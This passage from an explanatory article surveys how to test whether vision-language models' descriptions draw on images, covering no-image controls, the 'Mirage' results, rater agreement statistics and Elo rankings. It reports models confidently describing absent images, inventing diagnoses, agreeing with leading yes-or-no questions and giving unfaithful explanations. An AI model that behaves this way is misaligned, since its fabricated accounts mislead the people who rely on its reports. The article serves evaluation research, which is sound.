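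The example is less impressive than it looks, because people picked the useful words out of the gibberish and the question needed only those few words. An and colleagues think the words are too coarse for precise classification. They argue this is why a VLM can be worse than its encoder at naming an object but still good at checking the encoder's answer. In one of their examples, a conventional classifier labelled a man's cap a bathing cap, and GPT-4V rejected the label because he seemed to be wearing a uniform.

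The logit lens also misses some of the language in image vectors. *LatentLens* (2026) compared these vectors with those of words in context, instead of isolated vocabulary items, and could interpret more of the image vectors at every layer. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, found readable words even at the start of the language model. They identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that Qwen3-VL uses to read text in images. When they redirected these heads from written text to a bird's wing, the model produced the word "feathers".

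They then combined the weights of those heads into one matrix L and applied the logit lens to La instead of a. In the early layers, this identified common objects in a photograph far more reliably than the ordinary lens did. Feucht and colleagues also edited the vectors along the same directions, and one edit made a smaller Qwen3-VL model describe an ant as "an iPod resting on a green plant stem". The words they found therefore affect what the model writes, and aren't just something a probe can extract.

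This makes the logit-lens result for the squiggles less certain, because the ordinary lens may have missed words that a better one would find. But Feucht and colleagues tested things like clouds, feathers and phones. Their results fit the view that VLMs handle nameable things well, and don't show that VLMs also turn a bend in a moth's wing into a word.

A model can give a wrong answer about a detail with an ordinary name even when its internal vectors contain evidence for the right one. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reported that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes every time it was asked whether there was a lamp in 39 photographs without one. The author examined the model with Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a change in an internal vector would make more likely, now or later in the output. Objects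 in the photograph had a median rank of 16 among the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while "lamp" had a median rank of 111. An absent object that the question didn't mention ranked 430th. The ordinary logit lens also separated present objects from absent ones.

When the question offered a choice, such as "a lamp or a dog?", the model answered correctly 77 out of 78 times. Its internal vectors had distinguished the real object from the suggested one, but the yes-or-no question made the model agree with the suggestion. This result comes from one old model and a few kinds of object. Still, the naturalist would do better to ask "Does the wing have a pale band or a plain edge?" than "Does the wing have a pale band?"

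### Could a person find the words?

Some features that vision models use may be hard for anyone to describe. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with 377 people and six vision models. Two were trained on labelled images. The other four, including CLIP and SigLIP, are the kind of general-purpose model that VLM developers use as encoders.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few patterns from a list of thousands. They selected patterns that mattered for classifying ImageNet pictures. For each pattern, participants saw an artificial image that strongly activated it, along with nine photographs and heatmaps showing where it was active. Some participants then clicked where they thought the pattern would appear in a new photograph, while others wrote a short description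 of the pattern.

The clicks scored 86 for the larger label-trained model, 79.7 for CLIP and 71.4 for SigLIP, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Different people's descriptions of the same pattern, compared by the similarity of their text vectors, also agreed more for the label-trained model (0.519) than for CLIP (0.440) or SigLIP (0.443). These results suggest that part of what a typical VLM encoder picks up is hard to put into a short phrase, even for a person who has seen the best examples. A VLM's explanation could leave out such a feature because there is no good phrase for it.

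The same results count against the idea that training on labels necessarily produces features people can't describe, since the larger label-trained model did best. But that model had learned to distinguish a wide range of objects, which is quite different from fine-tuning a VLM on two similar moths. Across the six models, features were easier to describe when they were active in a small area of the image. They were also easier to describe in models that grouped broad categories much as people do. Agreement with people about finer visual distinctions made no clear difference.

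People were also poor judges of how well they had understood a feature. They were most confident about the descriptions they wrote for DINOv2, although that model had the lowest scores for both clicking and agreement.

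## Could the description have been written without seeing the image?

The naturalist's classifier could correctly describe a photograph as "a brown moth with a pale band on the edge of its wing" without taking any of that from the photograph. The question already contains the word "moth", many moths are brown, and a model that has predicted species B can generate a description of what B usually looks like.

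Even a small hint in the prompt can end up in a description. In *What a model sees with nothing to go on*, Monk (2026) used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without further training, to describe museum objects. An early version of the prompt included each object's title, and when the title was "Medal to Commemorate the Treaty of Versailles", the model reported those words as an inscription on the medal. It stopped making this kind of error when Monk removed the titles.

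### Four controls

In an image-free control, researchers ask the model the same question with the image removed, blanked or swapped for another. Each of these controls leaves some possibility untested, and a fourth control, which uses an image of an atypical member of the class, tests the last of these.

A tester can send the same prompt without the image, then check the answer against the real photograph. If a claim is still true, the prompt and general knowledge were enough to produce it. A refusal shows little, because it may only be a response to the missing image.

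**A blank image.** Replacing the photograph with a black rectangle still gives the model the usual number of image tokens, so it can't tell that the photograph is missing from a lack of tokens. *To See or To Please* (2026) also uses random noise, which contains no objects but is statistically closer to a photograph. If the descriptions get worse, the content of the image mattered. But the model can't recognise the species from a black rectangle either, so this control doesn't show whether the model was looking at the wing or only recognising a B moth and reciting the rest of the description from memory.

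**Another image of the same class.** The tester shows the model a second B moth and checks the resulting description against the first photograph. Anything still true could have come from the species alone. If the model's description is more accurate when it is shown the first photograph, it must have used details of that photograph. The best substitutes look similar overall but differ in the details that matter, and *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) chooses its pairs this way. However, nearly every B moth has a pale band, so this control can't show whether a model that mentions the band used the image.

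One test is to show the model an atypical member of the class. Moths lose scales as they age, so the naturalist could look for a photo of a worn B moth with no band left. If the model still writes "pale band", the phrase comes from what it learned about B moths in general. This tests only the description, not whether the label changes.

To put a number on the image's contribution, suppose 82% of the model's claims about the moths are true with the image and 70% without it:

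contribution of the image = 82 − 70 = 12 points

If the model scored 79% with another photograph of the same species, then 9 of the 12 points would come from recognising the species and only 3 from the particular photograph. Reporting only the 82% would therefore make the model seem better at seeing what is in the photograph than it is.

The naturalist also needs a fair number of claims. With 100 in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, as large as the difference itself. With 500, it is about 5 points, or somewhat more in practice, because claims in one description tend to be right or wrong together. The 12-point difference also doesn't measure the share of claims that the model based on the photograph, because the model may have seen that the moth was brown even though it would have guessed brown anyway.

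### Describing pictures that were never sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) made the best-known use of the no-image control in *Mirage*. They wrote 200 questions about pictures and gave them to models without any pictures. The question set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, licence plates and circuit diagrams. They called it a mirage when a model described the missing picture without expressing any doubt.

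The researchers tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all general-purpose models from 2025, without fine-tuning them. Each produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan*, course notes on the paper, lists rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt included a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence.

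The models gave specific answers. Gemini-3-Pro, when asked to identify a bird, named a red-shouldered hawk and cited the rusty bars across its chest. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were asked about the same missing tissue slide, and GPT-5 described kidney while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. In the medical categories, Gemini-3-Pro's invented diagnoses skewed heavily towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

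The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5, acting as judge, checked only whether an answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and every other answer counted as a mirage. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of judge on a smaller model and compared its labels with human ones. People agreed with only about half of the mirages it flagged. But their test included wrong images as well as blank ones, and a judge that reads only the answer can't tell when it correctly describes the wrong image. The error is probably smaller when there is no image.

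### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images, and computed

mirage score = 100% × (accuracy without images / accuracy with images)

The models averaged 70–80%, and the benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones generally highest. Lucky guesses inflate these figures. VQA-RAD, one of the benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model with 70% accuracy on them would get a mirage score of 71% by guessing at random whenever the image was missing.

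On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the first figure divided by the second, is therefore 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both figures lowers the score to 57%, which is still high. The paper also states that every model scored more points without images than it gained from having them, but by its own counts Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

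To test how well a model could do from text alone, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every general-purpose VLM they tested, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

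The moth classifier couldn't reach 90% accuracy without seeing the images. Its question is the same for every photograph, so a text-only model would average 50% if the two species were equally common. Its descriptions could more easily be written without the images, especially if the labels are real species names, because a language model may have been trained on a field guide that covers both species. Neutral labels such as A and B remove the clue that the names provide.

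Telling a model that the image is missing can lower its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-5.1's prompt saying that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess and a reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. They infer that the model works differently when it assumes an image is there. That is only one explanation of a result from one model, and the request for a reason could also have affected accuracy. Still, a no-image control should keep the original prompt, since a warning can make the text alone look less useful than it is.

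Their method for cleaning benchmarks, B-Clean, first has each model under comparison answer every question without images. It then removes any question that at least one model got right and compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, this left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

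Much of that removal would happen by chance. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. The filter also keeps questions whose text suggests a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell to 15.4%, below chance. Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering, not as an absolute measure. The naturalist could apply the same idea to descriptions by dropping the kinds of claim that the model gets right without a photograph, such as "the moth has two antennae".

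### An absent image and an ignored one

A model that describes an image when none is attached may still base its description on the image when there is one. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) adds that an answer alone doesn't show whether the model ignored an image it was given, so researchers have to compare answers with and without the image.

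Ahmed and colleagues found that an untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image supported the question 74% of the time when the image was blank. The rate was 38% with a wrong picture from the same field, such as another chest X-ray, and 24% with a real picture from an unrelated field, so the model evidently used some information from real pictures.

Fine-tuning on correct answers made this behaviour much worse. In a smaller development set, training the same model on valid pairs of images and answers raised its overall rate of unsupported answers from 44.7% to 96.4%, while its accuracy on real images rose from 49.0% to 56.2%. Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss. A model that ignores the image pays a penalty of

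H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If the question almost gives the answer away, this penalty is close to zero. For two equally common moths and a fixed question, it can be as high as 0.69, so label training does push the model to use the photograph for its label. But the loss covers only the label, and it never covers a blank or mismatched image.

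Part of the rise may come from a habit of answering briefly. Just telling the untuned model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%. When the researchers added blank and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response, the rate fell to 6.1%, but the model also declined to answer 22.2% of questions about valid images.

Wang (2026), in *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, found a smaller effect after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the answers to 10,000 multiple-choice questions about medical images. The results for 2,000 new questions were:

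| Image supplied | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct image | 51.70% | 52.80% |
| No image | 36.45% | 36.20% |
| Swapped image | 31.25% | 34.55% |

The gain with the correct image is within the margin of error, but the share of questions on which swapping the image changed the model's answer fell more clearly, by 5.6 points. In one case, the fine-tuned model received no image but still wrote that the image showed hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. The questions vary and often contain clues, so the moth classifier's labels should depend more on the image than this model's answers did.

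### Explanations of black images

An explanation can also score highly when the model isn't shown the image. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) asked Llama 3.2 Vision whether a photograph supported a sentence, contradicted it or did neither. They compared the model's explanations with human ones using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning rather than exact wording.

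BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token of both texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. For each token in the human text, it finds the most similar token in the model's text, and the average of these similarities is the recall, R. Doing the same in the other direction gives the precision, P. The final score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Even unrelated English sentences tend to get high raw scores, so small differences near the top of the scale can matter. The figures below are for one version of the prompt.

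| Model | Images | Label accuracy | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Real | 83.3% | 0.892 |
| Untuned | Real | 44.5% | 0.866 |
| Untuned | Black | 36.0% | 0.871 |

Replacing the photographs with black images slightly raised the untuned model's BERTScore, even though its labels got worse. One of its explanations shows how this can happen. When checking the sentence "the man is inside washing dishes", the model wrote that the image showed a person at a sink, washing dishes. A human explanation will usually mention the man and the dishes too, even if it denies that he is washing them, and this shared content raises the BERTScore.

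Pitta and colleagues didn't test the fine-tuned model on black images, so these results don't show whether it ignored the photographs. Its score may have improved because fine-tuning brought its wording closer to that of the human explanations, not because it picked up more detail from the photographs.

### The moth without its band

Researchers have tested models on atypical members of a class mainly by asking the models to count. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They tested 16 VLMs without fine-tuning them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual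 number.

Replacing the animal's name in the question, for example "parrot" with "animal", made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture rather than from its name, and then answered from what they already knew about it. A blank image can't reveal this, because it gives the model nothing to recognise. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some pictures had been altered.

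Earlier models did even worse on a different set of altered pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found that five VLMs answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly but averaged 17.05% on the altered pictures. Printing the subject's name on the altered picture, such as "Adidas" on a four-striped logo, lowered their scores by another two to six points. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 scored 78.3% on original images and 46.7% on altered ones.

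In the tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, models wrongly gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with a part removed and 22–36% of those with a part added. If descriptions follow the same pattern, the naturalist's model is more likely to report a band that has worn away than to overlook an extra one.

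## How well do the descriptions agree with human raters?

Someone has to look at the photographs to decide whether the classifier describes them accurately. The naturalist would do better to recruit other people than to do this alone, because she knows the species and hopes the descriptions will include "pale band". She can then measure how often the raters agree with the model and with one another.

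Researchers who have compared VLM descriptions with human ratings mostly tested VLMs with no special training for the task, and none of the studies below used a VLM trained on labels alone. How much people and models agree also depends heavily on what the researchers ask them.

### What to ask the raters

A researcher can ask people to describe the same photographs and compare their descriptions with the model's. This measures whether the model mentions what people mention, not whether its description is correct. If a rater describes the wings and the model correctly describes the antennae, the two texts will hardly overlap.

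Alternatively, raters can read the model's description next to the photograph and mark each claim true or false. This measures accuracy directly, but it is slow. In *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025), art history students marked the mistakes in artwork descriptions written by four untuned VLMs, as well as the details in an expert's description of the same work that each model had omitted. Each description took them 18 minutes on average. Most of the models made few mistakes, but even the best, GPT-4o, covered only 50.1% of the visual information in the experts' texts, which counting false claims alone would not have shown.

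Good prose may also sway raters. *ArtSeek* (2025), which presents a system for describing paintings, used a model to rewrite all the descriptions in one neutral style before people scored them.

People and the model can also answer the same question about every photograph, such as "Is a pale band visible?", or score how clear the band is. The answers are easy to compare, but they cover only the attributes the researcher thought of. A direct question can also change the model's output. For example, LLaVA answered yes for every photograph when asked whether it showed a lamp.

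Raters need only good eyesight and a few examples of what counts as a band to judge whether one is visible, but they need to know the moths to judge a rule statement about the two species. Ananthram and colleagues also had students compare pairs of descriptions, and checked their judgements against a specialist's. The correlation was 0.73 for mistakes but only 0.50 for omissions, so students seem to be better at spotting false statements than at deciding what is missing.

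### Hiding the model's answer

Raters who see a model's answer tend to adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Without help, a majority vote of five annotators included only 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had chosen for the main set of quotes. When other annotators saw GPT-4's tags as suggestions, this rose to 81–87%. GPT-4's F1 score against the annotators' tags rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its tags hadn't changed.

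Agreement among the annotators did not rule out bias, because they had all seen the same suggestions. With those suggestions, the share of GPT-4's tags that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

These were subjective judgements about text, and raters are less open to suggestion when they check whether a wing has a band. But *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a weak tendency to under-report errors even when people did an objective task, checking an AI system's annotations of emission tables.

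The species label could have the same effect. A rater who knows that the model answered B, and that B moths have a band, may see a faint band where there is none. Raters who check claims have to see them, but the naturalist can still hide the label. She can also mix in claims from descriptions of other photographs. If the raters accept many false ones, they aren't looking closely enough.

### Agreement beyond chance

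Suppose a rater and the model each say whether a band is visible in 100 photographs of moths. They agree on 80 of them, and each says yes to 70. This means that both say yes to 60, both say no to 20, and they split on the other 20. But two observers who say yes 70% of the time would often agree even if neither looked at the moths:

chance agreement = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

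κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

If each had said yes to 90 photographs and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be −0.11. They would never have agreed that a band was missing. The naturalist therefore needs plenty of moths without a band in her test.

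Chance agreement is lower when there are more possible answers. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), a rule-based program and a person who couldn't see its answers agreed on 80.8% of 120 explanations. That is almost the same percentage as for the moths, but kappa was higher, at 0.78.

Estimating kappa precisely also takes a lot of data. With 100 photographs, the 95% margin of error on the moth figure is about ±0.19. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated such margins for published kappas between people and vision models, and found that each model's range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

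### Comparing scores

When raters score the band from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. A rank correlation instead measures whether the rater and the model put the photographs in a similar order. If there are no ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of photographs and d is the difference between the two ranks of one photograph. Suppose the rater ranks five moths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from the clearest band to the faintest, and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the differences are 1, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8.

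Kendall's τ compares how the rater and the model order each pair of photographs. They agree on eight of the ten pairs and disagree on two, so τ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Neither measure can detect a constant error, so a model that overrates every band by one point still gets a perfect rank correlation.

### How well do people agree with each other?

People's own disagreements limit how closely any model can match them. The noise ceiling is an estimate of this limit. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, estimated it for ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. They repeatedly split the raters into two random groups, averaged each group's scores for each image, and calculated the correlation r between the two sets of averages. Because each group contains only half the raters, they then applied a standard correction:

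reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

noise ceiling = √reliability

If the ratings from two groups of moth raters correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the average rating is 0.75, and the ceiling on a model's expected correlation with that average is 0.87. A model that correlates with the average rating at 0.52 has reached 60% of the ceiling.

The ceiling on agreement rises sharply with the number of raters. For ratings of how safe places looked to pedestrians, *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) put the ceiling at 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. The ceiling also depends on the attribute being rated. In *TangPoetryBench* (2026), people rated AI-generated illustrations of poems and agreed most on objective qualities and least on emotional and overall judgements. The naturalist therefore needs a separate ceiling for each attribute.

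A model can exceed the average agreement between two people, which is sometimes used as a ceiling, without being better than people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared vision models with ten people on a test of visual grouping, using kappa to measure whether they made mistakes on the same items. Pairs of people averaged 0.489, and the strongest models scored 0.54–0.59 against the whole panel. But a panel's average is less noisy than one person's answers, and the most typical person scored 0.616 against it.

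### Why similar texts can mislead

A model's text can resemble human texts even when it makes different points. For *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,227 photographs from an online forum where photographers ask for criticism. Each photograph came with three critiques by other people. Nine VLMs, none fine-tuned for the study, then wrote critiques based on the photograph and the text of the photographer's post.

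One similarity measure turns each critique into a single vector and compares the vectors. Taken at face value, its scores mean that the models agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. The models scored 0.59–0.65 against the human critiques, while the human critiques scored only 0.51 against one another.

When the researchers then removed the photographs, the models' scores fell by only about 0.03 on average, and LLaVA-1.6's score rose. The strongest models depended more on the photographs, with drops of 0.094 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.072 for GPT-5.5. Much of the similarity still came from the photographer's post and the usual style of a critique.

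Description length also affected the scores. Ghiasvand and colleagues also used a version of BERTScore in which unrelated texts score about zero. Gemma 4 scored −0.07 with no length limit. Asking for 20–45 words in the prompt raised its score to 0.18, above the human baseline of 0.11.

Two people then read 150 pairs of critiques, one written by a model and one by a person, and rated how similar each pair was in substance. The average rating was 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant "mostly different". The two raters gave the same score to only 31.8% of the pairs.

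The models tended to mention everything. At least 97% of each model's critiques discussed composition, compared with 48% of the human ones. For mood, the figures were 61–83% and 10.5%. These counts come from a keyword search that probably missed more in the human texts, so the true gaps may be smaller. Critiques that mention everything would overlap with almost any human critique, just as a moth classifier that always listed wings, antennae and colour would overlap with almost any human description of a moth.

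### Art historians judge a model's features

Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, asked experts about the visual features behind a VLM's labels instead of the text it wrote. They used 2,500 paintings in five styles, including Baroque and Romanticism, and cut each painting into 16 patches. An untuned Qwen3 model named the style of every patch, and the researchers recorded its internal vector as it produced the name. They then broke these vectors down into 128 recurring patterns, or concepts:

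Z ≈ UV

Z contains the recorded vectors, U contains the concepts, and V gives the strength of each concept in each patch. The values in V can't be negative, and the method favours solutions in which each patch contains only a few concepts. The researchers represented each concept by the 24 patches in which it was strongest.

Six art historians first judged whether the patches for each concept belonged together. For 93 of the 128 concepts (73%), the majority score was at least 3 out of 5. Agreement among the historians was 0.52 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles several raters and graded scores.

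The historians then looked at 50 paintings. They named each painting's style first and couldn't change their answer later. Next they saw three concepts, some that the method had linked to the painting and some chosen at random, without knowing which were which. They judged whether each concept was visible in the painting and relevant to the style they had named. Finally, they learned the model's label and judged whether the concepts were relevant to it.

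The historians judged that 17% of the 75 concepts linked to the paintings were not visible in the painting, compared with 70% of the random concepts. They judged 29% irrelevant to the model's label, compared with over 90% of the random ones. So the model's features mostly made sense to experts, although the random concepts were a weak comparison because the method had picked them from those absent from the painting. The historians also belonged to the research team, which makes the blind design especially important.

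The six historians' judgements of style limit how much agreement to expect. Kappa was 0.52 among the historians and averaged 0.55 between each historian and the official labels.

Some disagreements concerned subject matter. For example, the model linked trees and forests with Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. But the historians never read an explanation by the model. The study therefore suggests that a VLM often has sensible features to report, but it doesn't show that the model would report them.

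### One attribute at a time

A model can agree well with people on an overall judgement but disagree with them about the details. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of AI-generated images for overall quality and for six attributes, such as anatomy and style. GPT-4o's judgements of overall quality had a correlation of 0.46 with people's, but a kappa of only 0.18, probably because kappa counts "slightly better" and "much better" as disagreement. Only one person rated each pair, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from noise in the human ratings.

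The models also seemed to weigh the attributes differently than people did. People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except whether the image contained the objects in the prompt, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlated strongly with that one.

Parthasarathy and colleagues then built a simpler test for each of four attributes and fine-tuned small LLaVA models for these tests. Those models are the closest here to the naturalist's classifier because most of their training answers for the tests were fixed sentences built around the correct label, though they were also trained on general image questions and comparisons. The first three columns show accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and the last shows correlation with a target score.

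| Judge | Anatomy | Position of objects | Style | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.2% | 99% | 79% | 0.671 |
| Best fine-tuned LLaVA | 57.6% | 91.2% | 81.8% | 0.847 |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 75.2% | 61.8% | 0.583 |
| LLaVA without this training | 50.0% | 52.0% | 57.2% | −0.010 |

Fine-tuning brought LLaVA close to the human score on position and slightly above it on style. On aesthetics, the fine-tuned LLaVA matched the target score better than a person did. Another AI model produced that score, so the result shows that LLaVA was better at imitating that model, but not necessarily better at judging aesthetics.

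On anatomy, the models had to determine whether the joints of a computer-generated body were in a possible position. The best of dozens of training runs reached 57.6%, and it included no anatomy examples. The best run with them reached 55.4%, so the models learned very little from the labels.

In a further experiment, general-purpose models had to state the joint angles before classifying the image. The angles were reasonable, but classification accuracy was still only 46% for the GPT and Gemini models and 54% for Claude, so an accurate description didn't ensure a correct classification.

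The general-purpose models in that study date from 2024, but newer ones also judge aesthetics differently from experts. In *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, the best of 20 leading models reliably picked both the best and the worst image in 26.5% of sets, compared with 68.9% for human experts.

### When agreement is the wrong target

A model's descriptions can agree with those of human raters even when the model uses different features. If the naturalist's model output "band" whenever a photograph showed bark, and bark matched the species 90% of the time, its descriptions would agree with those of perfect raters on 90% of the photographs. With equal numbers of each species, kappa would be 0.80.

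Re Depaolini and Hasson found something similar in vision networks they trained to predict people's authenticity ratings. Several reached about 80% of the noise ceiling, but heatmaps of the image regions they relied on generally agreed only weakly between types of network, so they can't all have been using the same cues as people. One family mostly tracked image quality, which tends to correlate with how authentic an image looks.

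In *WeNLEX* (2026), Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira argue that chest X-ray models trained on human explanations give explanations that are plausible but not faithful to how the models classify the images.

A model can also be right about something people miss. If it correctly reports the slight bend in the wing of a B moth, raters who overlook the bend will mark the claim false, and agreement among the raters wouldn't reveal the mistake. Re Depaolini and Hasson cite earlier research in which people did no better than chance at telling some real faces from fake ones, but still agreed as a group about which looked real.

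Kappa can even fall to zero because a model is always right, if researchers calculate it from whether each answer is correct, as they did for the visual grouping test. If a rater is right 80% of the time and the model is always right, they match on 80% of the items. Chance agreement is also 0.8 (1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2), so kappa is 0. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that this kind of kappa must approach zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%.

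Experts can also change their minds about a feature. The art historians didn't at first see why a concept made up mainly of black-and-white illustrations was relevant to a colour painting by Rossetti. It made sense to them once they considered it with the painting's other concepts, which together pointed to Romanticism. If raters reject the bend in the wing, the naturalist should measure it on enlarged photographs before deciding the model is wrong.

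## What do Elo scores and other pairwise rankings show?

People often find it easier to choose the better of two descriptions than to score one from 1 to 5. A pairwise ranking turns many such choices into one score per entrant. The best-known such score is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo developed for chess players.

The naturalist could have people compare pairs of descriptions to rank the models that wrote them. The classifier could also compare pairs of photographs, and the resulting ranking of photographs would give some evidence of what the classifier responds to.

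### How wins become ratings

Every entrant in an Elo system has a rating, R. Before A meets B, the system computes the score it expects A to get:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the comparison, it updates A's rating:

new R_A = R_A + K × (result − E)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one comparison can move a rating. If two entrants both start at 1500, each has an expected score of 0.5. With K = 32, the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points, so the ratings become 1516 and 1484. An entrant rated 100 points higher than its opponent is expected to win 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points higher is expected to win 76% of the time.

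Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. If the same two entrants meet again and the earlier loser wins, it gains 17.5 points this time because it had the lower rating. Each has now won once, but the more recent winner leads by 1501.5 to 1498.5. Giving recent wins more weight makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over the years, but not for a fixed set of descriptions.

The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by fitting all the comparisons at once. It gives each entrant a strength, s, and assumes that

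P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

A computer then finds the strengths that make all the results most probable. That probability is a product with one factor per comparison, so the order of the comparisons doesn't affect it. If the two entrants win once each, they get equal strengths. If A wins 64 comparisons out of 100, the gap in strength is ln(64/36), or 0.58. Multiplying by 400/ln 10 (about 174) converts this to the Elo scale, where the gap is again 100 points. Researchers often call these scores Elo scores too.

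Both formulas use only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating wouldn't change any predictions, so a rating of 1600 means nothing outside its own pool. In *AUV-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models design user interfaces, for example, some models won close to 80% of their comparisons, but the leading models' designs scored only 2.78–3.18 out of 5 on an absolute scale calibrated to human ratings.

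### Ranking the models that write descriptions

A rating also depends on what the judge has to decide. In a comparison of 13 general-purpose VLMs on ten image collections, researchers drew 10,000 random pairs of answers per collection and asked Llama 3.2 which answer better matched the correct class name. The average ratings ran from 924 to 1037, so the best model would be expected to win 66% of comparisons with the worst. Phi-3-Vision came third, but it had the lowest average, 44.4%, when Llama 3.2 marked each answer right or wrong by itself. Both results are little evidence of how well the models describe images, because the judge compared the answers with a class name and not with the picture.

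In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) ranked full descriptions of everyday photographs. They first asked people to score each description from 1 to 5, but the scores were too inconsistent, so they had people compare descriptions in pairs instead. Graduate students cast 6,522 votes on descriptions written by people and by 14 VLMs, none of them fine-tuned for the study. The researchers told the students to reward precise statements and good coverage of the picture, penalise invented objects heavily, and ignore length unless a description was noticeably too long. Each vote took 142 seconds on average. Two students judging the same pair agreed 78.2% of the time.

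GPT-4o, the top model, ranked level with or slightly above the human writers, partly because they sometimes overlooked details that it included. A true description can lose to a more informative one. In one comparison, Llama 3.2 described the figure in a mural as a woman in a blue robe, while GPT-4o suggested a deity or spiritual figure. GPT-4o won the vote, and Cheng and colleagues considered "a woman" precise but much less informative. By the same standard, "a brown moth on bark" would probably lose to a longer description that also mentioned a pale band and feathery antennae. If the raters couldn't make out the antennae in the photograph, the longer description might win even if that detail was false.

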